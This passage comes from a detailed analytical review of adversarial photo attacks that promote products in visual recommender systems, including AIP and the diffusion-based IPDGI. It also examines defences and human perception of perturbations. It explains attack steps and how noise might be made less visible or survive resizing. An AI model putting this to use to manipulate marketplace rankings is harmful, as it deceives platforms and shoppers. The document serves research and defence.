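Whether the claim holds for EXPA depends on what counts as success. If any improvement on the original photo counts, an epsilon of 8 is enough for all three recommenders on Amazon. It raises the hit rate fourfold on VBPR and about thirteenfold on DVBPR. Liu and Larson stress that small improvements matter a lot on an enormous platform, and reaching one more user in a thousand would mean 10,000 more users among ten million. But if success means getting most of what the attack can deliver, a merchant using EXPA needs an epsilon of 16 or more on both VBPR and DVBPR.

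On Tradesy, EXPA did not beat the original photos against AlexRank or VBPR at any epsilon. The VBPR rates are so low that they are uncertain. In the 100-item test with an epsilon of 32, EXPA scored 0.0009, below the original photos' 0.0025, but over all 1,000 items it had raised the rate from 0.0022 to 0.0048.

Liu and Larson also found signs that, with the same limit on pixel changes, recommenders are easier to attack when they use shorter lists of learned numbers for each user and item. A platform that shortens these lists to save storage may therefore allow merchants to succeed with fainter changes.

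Liu and Larson varied epsilon and support their claim about appearance with example images at each value. They report no similarity scores or viewer tests. An epsilon of 32 is large enough to leave visible noise on a plain background, but they don't establish the epsilon between 4 and 32 at which shoppers begin to notice the noise.

### What the limit restricts

These comparisons also depend on whether epsilon limited the total change to each photo. The text says that it did: the final image is the original plus a clipped perturbation. The printed algorithm works differently. In every round it

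- computes a change δ that improves the attack on the current image,
- clips δ to between −ε and +ε,
- adds δ to the image,
- adds δ again and clips the result to the valid range of colour values.

None of these steps compares the image with the original photo. With an epsilon of 4, a colour value could move by 8 levels per round and cross the whole scale in 32 rounds, and EXPA runs for 5,000 rounds. Taken literally, the algorithm limits each step but barely limits the total change, so the lowest possible PSNR for each epsilon would no longer apply.

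The results suggest that the experiments limited the total change. EXPA uses the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01, which usually moves a value by no more than about 0.01 per round, or 2.6 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. If the limit applied only to single steps, it would almost never take effect, and epsilons of 4 and 32 would produce nearly the same images. Yet EXPA's hit rate on DVBPR is 26 times higher at 32 than at 4. The second addition of δ and the missing comparison with the original are therefore probably misprints. Liu and Larson released their code, so anyone relying on their epsilons can check which version they ran.

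### Whether a merchant can afford a visible change

Liu and Larson make two arguments for studying strong perturbations. First, platforms cannot catch them. Experts who know what to look for could identify the altered photos, but the catalogues are too large and change too fast for anyone to inspect every image. Liu and Larson compare this with the known difficulty of keeping banned and unsafe products off such sites. Second, the altered photos do not deceive buyers about the product, because they still show the item a customer would receive.

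Unlike a banned product, which can stay online because few people look at its page, a promoted photo must be shown to many people for the attack to work. At INSA's hit rate of 0.7039, one photo would appear in the top five recommendations of about 24,000 Amazon users. Even a non-expert could find a grainy photo odd, and any of these users could report it. Liu and Larson's experiments provide no evidence on whether they would.

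Liu and Larson also consider the possibility that shoppers do avoid products with visibly perturbed photos. Attackers would then have to make weaker changes that nobody notices, and defences such as adversarial training might work better.

HR@5 counts appearances in the top five, not clicks, but it can be used to estimate how much loss of appeal a merchant could tolerate. With EXPA on DVBPR, the hit rate rises from 0.0313 at an epsilon of 16 to 0.0554 at 32. If clicks are proportional to the number of users who see the item in their top five, the higher epsilon brings more clicks only if the noisier photo keeps at least 57% of the cleaner photo's clicks per view. Compared with an epsilon of 8, it needs to keep only 16%. For INSA on AlexRank, going from 4 to 32 increases clicks only if the photo keeps 95%, so even a slight loss of appeal would make the stronger attack pointless. The insider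 who attacks AlexRank or VBPR therefore has the least reason to risk a visible change, while the outsider has the most.

A merchant may also be able to make large changes less noticeable. Liu's 2020 paper with Zhengyu Zhao and Larson is about making large perturbations imperceptible by measuring them with a perceptual colour distance. AIP doesn't use this technique and allows the same change on a white background as on a busy fabric.

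### A visible change that looks like advertising

SEMA avoids the trade-off between image quality and attack strength. The merchant can use sharp, well-lit pictures of both products. Anyone can see the pair of jeans in the photo, but the change probably doesn't look suspicious, though Liu and Larson did not ask any customers whether it did.

SEMA raised the hit rate most for DVBPR on Amazon, from 0.0010 to 0.0181. That is almost the rate for items that users actually chose and about twice what EXPA achieved there with an epsilon of 8, although the EXPA figure comes from the smaller set of items. A merchant with an image editor could therefore do better than an expert who keeps the noise faint. Elsewhere the gains were small, and on Tradesy SEMA lowered the hit rate for AlexRank and DVBPR. These weaker results are consistent with Cohen and colleagues' finding that replacing a photo with that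 of a popular product rarely brought an item into the top 20.

A platform could stop the crude version of the attack by forbidding captions and additional products in main photos. A rule against showing a person wearing the shoes with popular jeans would be harder to write, and Liu and Larson expect such images to be even less noticeable when a listing has several photos.

### Compression and other defences

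Platforms often compress the photos that merchants upload, and compression can remove small perturbations. Liu and Larson tested two simple treatments on the 100-item set. They applied JPEG compression at five levels from 90% to 10%, and they reduced the bit depth, the number of bits that store each colour value, from the usual 8 to between 7 and 2. They counted a treatment as successful if it lowered the altered item's HR@5 to the average for original photos or below.

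The two treatments stopped INSA only with DVBPR on Tradesy. At one or more levels, they stopped EXPA with all three recommenders on Amazon and with VBPR and DVBPR on Tradesy. The success with VBPR on Tradesy means little, however, because EXPA had left those items below the rate for original photos even before treatment.

A strong perturbation is hard to remove by reducing an image's bit depth. At 4 bits, a colour value can take 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on the 0 to 255 scale. A change of 32 moves a value by about two levels, while a change of 4 usually disappears in rounding. At 3 bits the levels are about 36 apart, but many changes of 32 still move a value to the next level. A merchant who reduces epsilon to make the noise less visible therefore probably also makes it easier to remove, though Liu and Larson do not report how the treatments work on weaker attacks.

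The platform would have to apply the treatment to every photo, because it doesn't know which ones a merchant has altered. Liu and Larson note that an image at 10% of its original size, or with only 2 or 3 bits per colour value, contains little or no information about the item. They did not test the treatments on SEMA, but any processing strong enough to keep the recommender from detecting the jeans would also keep it from detecting the shoes.

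Adversarial training did not help either. Liu and Larson trained a version of AMR, the more robust variant of VBPR, and INSA's hit rate against it on Amazon was 0.7476, compared with 0.2678 against ordinary VBPR. EXPA's hit rate was also slightly higher, at 0.0185 compared with 0.0150. Liu and Larson's version perturbs the model's parameters during training, whereas Tang and colleagues perturbed the image features, so the result may not apply exactly to the original method.

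Liu and Larson also consider a classifier that checks photos at upload. They think it could catch INSA and EXPA images if the platform knew the exact attack and its settings, but that an attacker who knew the classifier could adapt the perturbation to evade it. They think a classifier is unlikely to work against SEMA, because SEMA images resemble those of honest merchants. In the dissertation *Perspectives on Adversarial Machine Learning in Intelligent Information Systems*, which includes the AIP paper as a chapter, Liu (2025) suggests that system owners reconsider whether they need data from outside sources. A marketplace could partly follow this advice by ranking new products without their photos, but the cold start problem would then return.

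## Why people can see a change of 32 grey levels

Liu and Larson found that some attacks need an epsilon of 16 or 32 to have most of their effect, but they did not measure when shoppers begin to notice the noise. Vision scientists have measured how strong a pattern must be before people can see it. Their results give an estimate of how visible a change of 32 levels is, which can be checked against several experiments with adversarial images.

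### From grey levels to contrast

Whether people see a pattern depends mainly on its contrast, the difference in light between its bright and dark parts relative to the total. For stripes, the usual measure is Michelson contrast:

contrast = (L_max − L_min) / (L_max + L_min)

L_max and L_min are the luminances of the bright and dark stripes, meaning the amount of light they send to the eye. A plain surface has a contrast of 0, and a pattern whose dark stripes give off no light has a contrast of 1.

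Pixel values are not proportional to luminance. Most images on the web use a coding called sRGB, and a screen turns a grey value v into light roughly as follows, except for the darkest values:

L = ((v/255 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

White has a luminance of 1 on this scale. A mid-grey of 128 has about 0.22, although its pixel value is half that of white.

Suppose an attack with an epsilon of 32 turns a mid-grey patch into stripes one pixel wide that alternate between grey levels 96 and 160. Their luminances are 0.117 and 0.352, and the contrast is about 0.50. With an epsilon of 4, the grey levels are 124 and 132, the luminances are 0.202 and 0.231, and the contrast is about 0.07.

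In a real attack, the red, green and blue values of a pixel often move in different directions, which turns part of the change into a shift in colour. Green contributes about 72% of a grey pixel's luminance, so if red and blue move against green, the change in luminance is still a little over 40% of what it would be if all three moved together. Fine colour patterns are harder to see than fine light-and-dark patterns, so coloured speckle is somewhat less visible than the grey stripes in this example.

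### The faintest pattern people can detect

The detection threshold is the lowest contrast at which people can detect a pattern. To measure it in *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels*, Wuerger, Ashraf and colleagues (2020) showed people a small striped patch in one of the four quadrants of a screen and asked which quadrant it was in. A program adjusted the contrast between trials until it found the level at which people could only just answer correctly. Participants could look for as long as they liked.

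The threshold depends on how fine the stripes are. Vision scientists measure fineness as spatial frequency, the number of light-dark pairs, or cycles, per degree of the viewer's visual field. A degree is about a centimetre on a screen 60 cm away. The contrast sensitivity function describes how sensitivity, which is 1 divided by the threshold, changes with spatial frequency. People are most sensitive at around 3 cycles per degree, and sensitivity falls steeply for finer patterns.

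One widely used set of measurements is ModelFest, which includes striped patches from 1.12 to 30 cycles per degree. It contains the thresholds of 16 people for 43 patterns, as Watson and Ahumada (2005) describe in *A standard model for foveal detection of spatial contrast*. A simple formula fitted to these data gives the relative sensitivity at frequency f as

e^(−f/7.4) − 0.85 × e^(−(f/1.9)²)

The formula gives only the shape of the curve. Adults with normal sight can typically detect a contrast of 0.01 or slightly less at the best frequencies. Taking 0.01 as the lowest threshold gives these estimates for the striped patch:

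| Cycles per degree | Approximate threshold | Epsilon 4 (contrast 0.07) | Epsilon 32 (contrast 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.026 | 2.6 times the threshold | 19 times |
| 4 | 0.010 | 6 times | 48 times |
| 8 | 0.018 | 4 times | 28 times |
| 16 | 0.052 | 1.3 times | 10 times |
| 30 | 0.35 | 0.2 times | 1.4 times |

On plain grey, an epsilon of 32 is far above the threshold of visibility, except in patterns at the finest scale. An epsilon of 4 is also visible when the pattern is coarse, but not when it is very fine.

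These estimates are rough. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) combines measurements from 18 studies in one model, with a typical error of 3.59 decibels, or a factor of about 1.5. Sensitivity also declines with age. These uncertainties matter for an epsilon of 4, which is close to the threshold at 16 cycles per degree, but hardly matter for an epsilon of 32, which is ten times that threshold.

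How fine the pattern looks depends on the screen and the viewing distance. On a desktop monitor with 96 pixels per inch, seen from 60 cm, about 40 pixels fit into one degree. Stripes one pixel wide then have a frequency of 20 cycles per degree, where the contrast threshold is about 0.09. An epsilon of 32 still produces more than five times that contrast, while an epsilon of 4 falls slightly below the threshold.

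Adversarial noise is rarely as regular as these stripes. Neighbouring pixels often change in the same direction, by chance or because the network responds to larger shapes, and this adds coarser patterns that people see more easily.

### Texture hides noise and white does not

The thresholds above apply to plain backgrounds. Masking makes a pattern harder to see on top of another pattern, especially one of similar fineness and direction. To be visible there, the noise must exceed a just-noticeable difference, the smallest difference that people can reliably detect. A coarse knitted jumper already has high contrast, so noise has to add a good deal to it before anyone sees a difference. Bradley (2014) built masking into a model of human detection and tested it with measurements on uniform, noisy and natural backgrounds.

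The plain white background of many product photos offers none of this protection, but it limits the attack in one way, since a value of 255 cannot rise. With an epsilon of 32, a white background can only alternate between 255 and 223, and the contrast is about 0.15. The table compares this with mid-grey, where values can move both ways:

| Epsilon | Contrast on mid-grey | Contrast on white |
|---|---|---|
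| 4 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

On the desktop monitor with a threshold of 0.09, single-pixel stripes on white are barely visible at an epsilon of 32 and slightly below the threshold at 16. Stripes two or more pixels wide are well above the threshold at both values.

The brightness of white areas also helps the viewer see the change. Wuerger and colleagues found that sensitivity to light-and-dark patterns rises with background brightness up to 200 candelas per square metre and falls sharply beyond that. Many monitors show white at roughly that level.

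Values at 255 can only fall, so the attack also darkens the background overall. If half of the values drop to 223, the average is 239, and the background gives off about 13% less light. Product photos with a white background usually sit on a white web page, where their edges are invisible. After the attack, the photo would stand out as a pale grey rectangle, even to a viewer too far away to see any grain. An epsilon of 4 darkens the background by less than 2%, which is much harder to notice.

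Dark products are a problem for the attacker too. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) notes that small perturbations can look larger in dark regions. On a dark shoe with a value of 50, an epsilon of 32 allows values from 18 to 82 and a contrast of about 0.87. Screen reflections lower this contrast, and glare from the white around the shoe makes the viewer less sensitive to it.

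### Being swayed by a change without losing sight of the object

Some experiments with adversarial images tested whether viewers noticed that an image had been altered. Others tested whether the alteration pushed viewers toward a wrong answer, or whether viewers could still name the object. These are different questions, because people can easily see noise on a photo of a cat and still recognise the cat, and they can also lean toward an answer without knowing why.

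Elsayed and colleagues tested whether images that fool neural networks can also mislead people. They chose an epsilon of 32 because they considered it large enough to notice on the screen but small enough that a person with unlimited time would still recognise the object. They did not ask participants whether the pictures looked altered.

In their experiment, 38 people sat 61 cm from a screen. Each image appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns that interrupted the viewer's processing of it. Participants then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The attack altered a picture of a cat so that ten neural networks classified it as a dog, or the reverse. As a control, the researchers added the same perturbation upside down, which kept the amount of noise the same but almost never fooled the test networks.

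The attacks made people less accurate. Of the 35 participants who judged cats and dogs, 29 did worse on attacked images than on clean ones, and 22 did worse on attacked images than on images with the noise turned upside down. In another test, which used a slightly higher epsilon of 40, both answers were wrong because the picture showed something else, such as an aeroplane. Participants chose the class that the attacker wanted more often than chance.

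Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report the same experiment again in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, with an increase in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. They also repeated the cat and dog task online with 50 people and no time limit. Participants chose wrongly for 13.5% of attacked images and 8.9% of control images, so even at an epsilon of 32 they correctly identified the animal in more than 86% of attacked images.

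The brief exposure was meant to make people less certain of what they saw, not to imitate shopping, although a shopper who scrolls quickly may also give each photo very little time. The photos also differed from those on a product page because Elsayed and colleagues squeezed their colour values into the range from 40 to 215 so that the attack could raise or lower every value. This would have turned a white background light grey and prevented the darkening described above.

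The other experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller changes, with epsilons of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Participants saw two altered versions of one picture side by side for as long as they wanted. They had to say which looked more like a cat, for example, even if the picture showed an omelette. Each of the three experiments had about 390 participants.

People leaned slightly toward the version that the networks rated as more cat-like. In the experiment where the two versions pointed to different classes, participants made the choice the attack predicted in 52% of trials at an epsilon of 2, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network not used to make the images made that choice in 85.3% of trials. The effect on people grew with epsilon, and they still made relatively few errors in naming the objects at an epsilon of 16.

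A result of 52% does not mean that people can see a change of 2 levels, because both versions were altered and participants did not have to find an altered image. A very weak influence can show up in an average over thousands of choices. Veerabadran and colleagues found no credible evidence that more conspicuous perturbations had more influence. A perturbation too faint to notice could therefore still slightly affect how a merchant's product looks to people, but the experiments did not test whether it could make a shoe more or less attractive.

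Researchers disagree somewhat about how similarly people and networks interpret adversarial images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people agreed only weakly with networks about these images, and that the agreement varied a lot between participants and pictures. It fell almost to chance when they controlled for the choice of images and answers. This finding has little bearing on whether people see the noise, because the experiments tested whether people classify the images as networks do.

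### Asking people to find the altered images

Recent studies have tested detection more directly, at several values of epsilon. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) is about altering photos of faces so that others cannot use them to train an image generator. Volunteers had to identify the perturbed image. They were right 88.3% of the time at an epsilon of 16 and 60.8% at 8, and they did no better than chance at 4. The published scores imply that chance was 50%.

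This fits the contrast estimates fairly well. Skin is smooth and masks little, and an epsilon of 4 on a mid-tone is close to the threshold for fine patterns. The study did not go up to 32, but people found a change half that size in almost nine cases out of ten, and the larger change is probably no harder to see.

A second study, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), found lower rates. Participants saw 25 altered and 25 clean images in random order and labelled each one as altered or clean. They identified 42% of the altered images at an epsilon of 16 and 27.4% at 8. These rates depend on how readily people call an image altered. Someone who labelled a random 42% of all images as altered would also identify about 42% of the altered ones, so interpreting the rates requires knowing how often participants mislabelled clean images, which they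 did more often at 8 than at 16.

The two studies differ in their images, their attacks and probably their tasks, and any of these could explain the gap. The second study's task, judging one image at a time, is closer to what a shopper does.

The second study also compared four attacks, all with an epsilon of 16. Ten participants each saw 40 images and had to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. They had been told that half of the images were perturbed, although all 40 were. They selected 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. Because participants had to choose exactly half of the images, they may have seen noise in many from the last two attacks but found others worse. The 30% is therefore not a detection rate. Still, the comparison shows that attacks with the same epsilon differ greatly in how noticeable they are.

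*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) also reports that people were poor at noticing attacks at small epsilons and far better at larger ones. It concludes that attacks with an epsilon of 8 may be too noticeable to count as truly successful.

Research on voting machines is a closer match for white product photos, because ballots are mostly plain paper. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examined digital images of ballot marks at several epsilons and reported that changes of up to 8 levels were imperceptible, changes of 16 were noticeable and changes of 32 were easily detectable. The researchers judged this from their own example images and did not test other viewers.

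In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), by contrast, six election security experts looked at physical examples and judged by majority vote that an epsilon of 16 was imperceptible. Printing probably softens fine noise, and paper has its own grain. One or two of the experts may also have seen the noise and been outvoted. The digital images are the better comparison for a photo on a screen.

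### A pixel limit does not measure similarity

Epsilon is a limit on the L-infinity norm. The experiments above suggest that a lower limit usually makes a change harder to see, but this does not make the norm a measure of perception. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) argues against two claims that researchers tend to make together when they use a norm in this way. The first is that a small norm is necessary for similarity, meaning that any two images that look alike have a small difference, and the second is that it is sufficient, meaning that any two images with a small difference look alike.

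A change can go unnoticed even if its norm is large. Gilmer and colleagues mention shifting an image by one pixel. In a photo of a dark shoe on white, this makes values at the shoe's edge jump from about 40 to 255 or back. The L-infinity norm is then about 215, almost seven times an epsilon of 32, yet no shopper would notice the shift. Sharif and colleagues point to small shifts and rotations that fooled a classifier. In their two examples, the largest change to a colour value was at least 0.87 on a scale of 0 to 1.

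Brightening every pixel in a photo by 40 levels, with no values clipped, also exceeds a limit of 32, but the result looks like the same product under a stronger lamp.

Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies, with 399 participants in total, to test whether a small norm is sufficient. In the L-infinity study, participants saw photos of 32 by 32 pixels and chose the best of ten labels, such as "bird" or "truck". One group saw the original photos. The other two saw adversarial versions with the same limit of 0.1, or 25.5 levels on the scale of 0 to 255. The researchers steered the attack toward a high SSIM for one of these two groups and toward a low SSIM for the other.

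| Photos shown | Participants | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 | 91% |
| Altered, SSIM kept high | 31 | 79% |
| Altered, SSIM kept low | 32 | 36% |

The same pixel limit therefore allowed some photos that most people could still name and others that most could not. The test measured recognition, and it is harder for an attack to prevent recognition than to make a visible change. Even the milder attack's 79% recognition rate was significantly below the rate for the originals, so that attack had also changed what people saw.

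These figures do not carry over directly to product photos. An object that covers only a few hundred pixels can disappear under noise of 25 levels, while the animals in the larger pictures of Elsayed and colleagues remained recognisable at 32. Sharif and colleagues also stress that their results do not prove that the changes in earlier adversarial images are visible. An attack with a loose limit can still produce a clean-looking image if its method avoids the visible changes that the limit allows.

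In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) prefers the L-infinity norm because an image within the limit usually still belongs to the same class, a reason that holds even when people can see the change. He compared handwritten digits and found that under other common norms, a different digit can be closer to the original than a noisy copy of the same digit. A 3 and a 7 from his examples differ by the full range of values in at least one pixel, so a small L-infinity limit rules out such a swap. A merchant's shoe photo altered with an epsilon of 32 would still belong to the same class because it still shows the shoe, even if it looks grainy.

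Replacing the norm with SSIM does not solve the problem. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.95 between a portrait and a version with another actor's face, but only 0.87 for a noisy copy of the portrait. A slight geometric change to an image of a horse produced an SSIM of 0.36, even though the horse looked the same.

Similarity scores also vary widely between attacks with similar limits. For a set of adversarial images that target detectors of AI-generated pictures, *RAID* (2025) reports an average SSIM of 0.85 at an epsilon of 8, 0.63 at 16 and 0.47 at 32. Cohen and colleagues reported 0.942 for an attack that could change a value by up to 20 levels. Their product photos and small steps evidently led to much less measured distortion than the limit alone would suggest. *RAID* does not call any of its perturbations imperceptible, because the scores measure distortion and not what people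 see.

### Epsilon 32 on a shopping page

A shopper who opens a photo at full size on a desktop screen should be able to see the noise at an epsilon of 32 if the attack uses most of its allowance, particularly on white or smooth surfaces. The contrast estimates and the ballot images both support this, and people reliably found altered faces at half that limit. Enlarging the photo makes the noise easier to see. At three times the size, the frequency of stripes falls from 20 cycles per degree to about 7, and the contrast threshold for seeing them falls from 0.09 to less than 0.02.

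Thumbnails help the merchant by hiding some of the change. When a program shrinks a photo to a quarter of its width and height, it averages each block of 16 pixels into one. Regular one-pixel stripes disappear completely, and random changes of plus or minus 32 shrink to a typical size of 8 levels. A white background still darkens, because values of 255 and 223 average to 239, so a thumbnail could look free of grain but have a greyish background.

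Phones have smaller pixels, which also hides fine noise, but only if the phone shows the photo at its full resolution. A 224 by 224 pixel photo stretched across half the width of a phone held at 30 cm has about 33 pixels per degree, which is slightly coarser than on the desktop monitor.

A merchant may not be able to rely on very fine noise, because many recommenders shrink a photo to a fixed size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, before they compute its features. If the merchant uploads a photo that is 1,000 pixels wide, single-pixel noise would largely average out before it reached the network. The perturbation has to extend over blocks of four or five pixels to survive the shrinking. On the desktop monitor, the finest pattern made of such blocks has a frequency of about 4.5 cycles per degree, close to where people are most sensitive. Recommender experiments that perturb the small image directly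 do not account for this need for coarser, more visible noise.

JPEG compression weakens coloured speckle because the files often store colour at a lower resolution than brightness, but mild compression probably has little effect. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) used LPIPS, which measures differences in network features, to compare an attack at epsilon 8 with two harmless operations. The attack scored 0.067, while saving the image again as a nearly lossless JPEG scored 0.006. Cropping the image by two pixels and resizing it scored 0.074, slightly more than the attack. The researchers do not claim that their perturbation is invisible, and they note that close inspection reveals it in a minority of images.

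Visibility also depends on where the shopper is looking. In *Detection of Gabor Patterns of Different Sizes, Shapes, Phases and Eccentricities*, Foley, Varadharajan and colleagues (2006) showed viewers patterns of 4 cycles per degree for 90 or 240 milliseconds. The detection threshold rose by an average of 0.47 decibels for each wavelength of distance from the centre of gaze. At 5 degrees, or about 5 cm on a desktop screen, the threshold would be roughly three times as high as at the centre. A shopper could therefore miss a faint perturbation on a neighbouring product, but a coarse pattern with an epsilon of 32 would still be well above the threshold on mid-grey.

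All these estimates concern what people can see when they try. The detection studies told participants to look for altered images, and none of them used product listings. No one has measured how many shoppers would notice the noise without a prompt and without the original beside it, or what they would make of it. An experiment would have to vary epsilon together with the size of the photo and the kind of background, since noise at a limit of 32 may go unnoticed in a thumbnail of a patterned shirt but be noticed as soon as a customer enlarges a photo of a white trainer.

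## The 2023 attack that builds the change into a diffusion model

People can usually see the noise at an epsilon of 32, so a merchant would like to remove the noise but keep its effect on the ranking. Chen and colleagues tried to do this with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. They posted their attack in 2023 and published it in 2024 as IPDGI (Item Promotion by Diffusion Generated Images). The attacker adds a perturbation to the product photo, and the diffusion model then redraws the photo. Chen and colleagues expect the result to look natural because the model learned from ordinary photographs.

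### From the reference item to the redrawn photo

To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise to photographs and teach a neural network to predict that noise. The trained network can turn pure noise into a new picture by removing a little noise at a time. It can also start from a real photo x₀ to which somebody has added noise in t steps:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) × z

Here z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the number of steps grows. The photo is slightly grainy after a few steps and almost entirely noise after the last one.

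Like the expert in Liu and Larson's EXPA attack, the IPDGI attacker knows which network the recommender uses to compute image features but doesn't know the users' tastes. The attacker

- sorts the catalogue's images into groups with similar features, using a standard method called k-means,
- takes the most popular item in the target item's group as the reference item,
- computes a perturbation δ in 30 rounds that moves the photo's features toward those of the reference item, and scales it to an epsilon of 16,
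- adds noise to the photo in 15 steps with the formula above, but with z + δ in place of z,
- has the diffusion model remove the noise step by step, with a penalty for departing from the original photo.

The grouping is meant to keep the perturbation small. If the reference item already resembles the target item, its features are easier to imitate.

Epsilon here limits δ before the mixing and denoising, so unlike in earlier attacks, it does not limit how far the finished photo can differ from the original. Chen and colleagues also tested an epsilon of 256, which is more than the full range of a colour value.

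### What could survive the denoising

The formula multiplies δ and the random noise by the same factor. Chen and colleagues do not give the values of ᾱₜ, but in a common schedule the noise variance per step rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. If IPDGI uses the first 15 steps of this schedule, the factor is about 0.06. The random noise then has a standard deviation of about 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, and a perturbation of 16 levels shrinks to about 1.

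This assumes that the 15 steps add only light noise, but the pseudocode describes the noisy image as complete Gaussian noise, which would have erased the product before denoising began. Light noise is more likely, because Chen and colleagues found that the images resembled the originals less as the number of steps grew.

A perturbation of one level could survive if it affects many neighbouring pixels in the same way. Suppose δ darkens a patch of 20 by 20 pixels by one level. Under noise of 8 levels, the darkening is undetectable in any single pixel but detectable in the average of all 400, because random noise typically shifts that average by only 0.4 levels. The denoiser may therefore treat the darker patch as part of the picture and remove only the noise. A viewer would hardly notice such a patch, but a feature network that adds up thousands of small contributions may still respond to it.

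A perturbation that changes neighbouring pixels in opposite directions looks much more like random noise, and the denoiser probably removes most of it. Chen and colleagues list redrawing a photo with a neural network as a possible defence against adversarial images. The denoising step may weaken the attack as it cleans up the photo. Comparing the features of the finished photo with those of the reference item would have measured this, but they report only the effect on rankings and image quality.

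### Small gains on beauty and baby products

Chen and colleagues tested IPDGI on two Amazon datasets. Beauty has 8,787 users and 1,480 items, and Baby has 6,158 users and 1,009 items. They removed users and items with fewer than ten interactions, then targeted the items with fewer than 20 interactions. This gave them 112 target items on Beauty and only 6 on Baby.

Chen and colleagues trained VBPR, DVBPR and AMR on the original photos, then replaced the photos of all target items. They measured the exposure rate (ER@K), another name for the hit rate (HR@K). For comparison, they also ran AIP, Liu and Larson's attack.

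| Dataset and recommender | ER@5, original | ER@5, AIP | ER@5, IPDGI | ER@10, original | ER@10, AIP | ER@10, IPDGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, VBPR | 0.0095 | 0.0091 | 0.0149 | 0.0270 | 0.0270 | 0.0273 |
| Beauty, DVBPR | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0171 | 0.0313 | 0.0314 | 0.0336 |
| Beauty, AMR | 0.0183 | 0.0173 | 0.0187 | 0.0312 | 0.0312 | 0.0317 |
| Baby, VBPR | 0.0180 | 0.0160 | 0.0187 | 0.0327 | 0.0320 | 0.0330 |
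| Baby, DVBPR | 0.0170 | 0.0168 | 0.0180 | 0.0338 | 0.0340 | 0.0348 |
| Baby, AMR | 0.0157 | 0.0153 | 0.0165 | 0.0317 | 0.0307 | 0.0333 |

IPDGI raised the exposure rate in every row, and also for the top 20. The largest gain was 57%, in ER@5 for VBPR on Beauty. The other 17 gains ranged from 0.6% to 11.8%.

Even the largest gain is limited to the top five. On average, about 47 more users saw a target item in their top five, but only about 3 more saw it in their top ten. For nearly all of the 47, the item must have moved up from places 6 to 10. A photo that suits users' tastes better should also lift items from below tenth place. The starting value of 0.0095 is also far below the other five, which range from 0.0153 to 0.0183, so the low baseline may explain part of the gain.

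On Baby, the ER@5 gains average four to six more users per target item. There are only six target items, so a single item that gained 26 users could account for the whole VBPR result.

Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs, error margins or significance tests, even though IPDGI uses different random noise on each run and so produces slightly different photos. The consistent direction of the gains is some evidence that the effect is real, but the 18 comparisons rest on only two sets of altered photos, and the top five, ten and twenty overlap. ER@5 also did not rise steadily with epsilon. It was higher at 32 and 64 than at 128, and highest at 256, which suggests that chance plays a considerable part.

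The exposure rates are also surprisingly high before any attack. If every user gets five of 1,480 items, the average item appears in 0.0034 of all lists (5/1,480). The unpopular target items on Beauty start at 0.0095 to 0.0183, about three to five times that rate, and those on Baby start at more than three times the average for that dataset. Chen and colleagues write that their rates look low because they ranked all items. Either the recommenders favoured items with few interactions, which would be unusual, or the ranking covered fewer items than the description suggests.

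The attack slightly reduced recommendation accuracy on Beauty, lowering NDCG@5 by between 2.9% and 3.9%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the attack's success in promoting unpopular items. But AIP lowered NDCG@5 by between 1.3% and 1.9% without promoting anything into the top five, so at least part of the loss may come from replacing photos.

### Why AIP barely worked in this test

AIP did not raise ER@5 in any of the six cases. In Liu and Larson's own experiments with Amazon men's clothing, EXPA raised the hit rate about ninefold on VBPR and 65-fold on DVBPR. Chen and colleagues used an epsilon of 32, as Liu and Larson did. They do not say which version of AIP they ran, but their description fits EXPA.

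The number of competing items does not explain the difference. Liu and Larson ranked 1,002 items for each user, and Chen and colleagues ranked 1,480 or 1,009. The competition was probably stronger in the earlier experiment, because a first model had already selected the most promising candidates from a much larger catalogue. A full catalogue contains many items that don't interest the user, so a target item should rise more easily in the ranking.

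The choice of target items is a more plausible reason. Liu and Larson promoted items with no interactions, while the target items on Beauty and Baby had at least ten each. Part of each target item's score in VBPR and AMR was therefore learned from interactions, and replacing the photo doesn't change that part. This cannot explain the failure on DVBPR, which scores an item by its photo alone.

A mismatch between image networks could explain the result for DVBPR. Chen and colleagues write that they used ResNet152, a public image network, to compute features for all three recommenders. If they trained DVBPR's own network as usual but used ResNet152 to compute the AIP perturbation, the attack may have changed the wrong features. But IPDGI would have had the same problem, and it did slightly better.

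The two attacks also differed in how they chose the reference item. Chen and colleagues first write that AIP picks a popular item at random, but later that it uses the most popular item for all targets, as Liu and Larson did. One popular item is a poor model for a catalogue of very different products. When Chen and colleagues removed the grouping from IPDGI and used the most popular item overall, ER@5 fell for all three recommenders on Beauty, in some cases below the rate for photos that the diffusion model had redrawn without any perturbation.

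Much of IPDGI's advantage may therefore come from its better reference item rather than from the diffusion model. Running AIP with a reference item from the same group, and without the diffusion model, would separate the two effects, but Chen and colleagues do not report this test.

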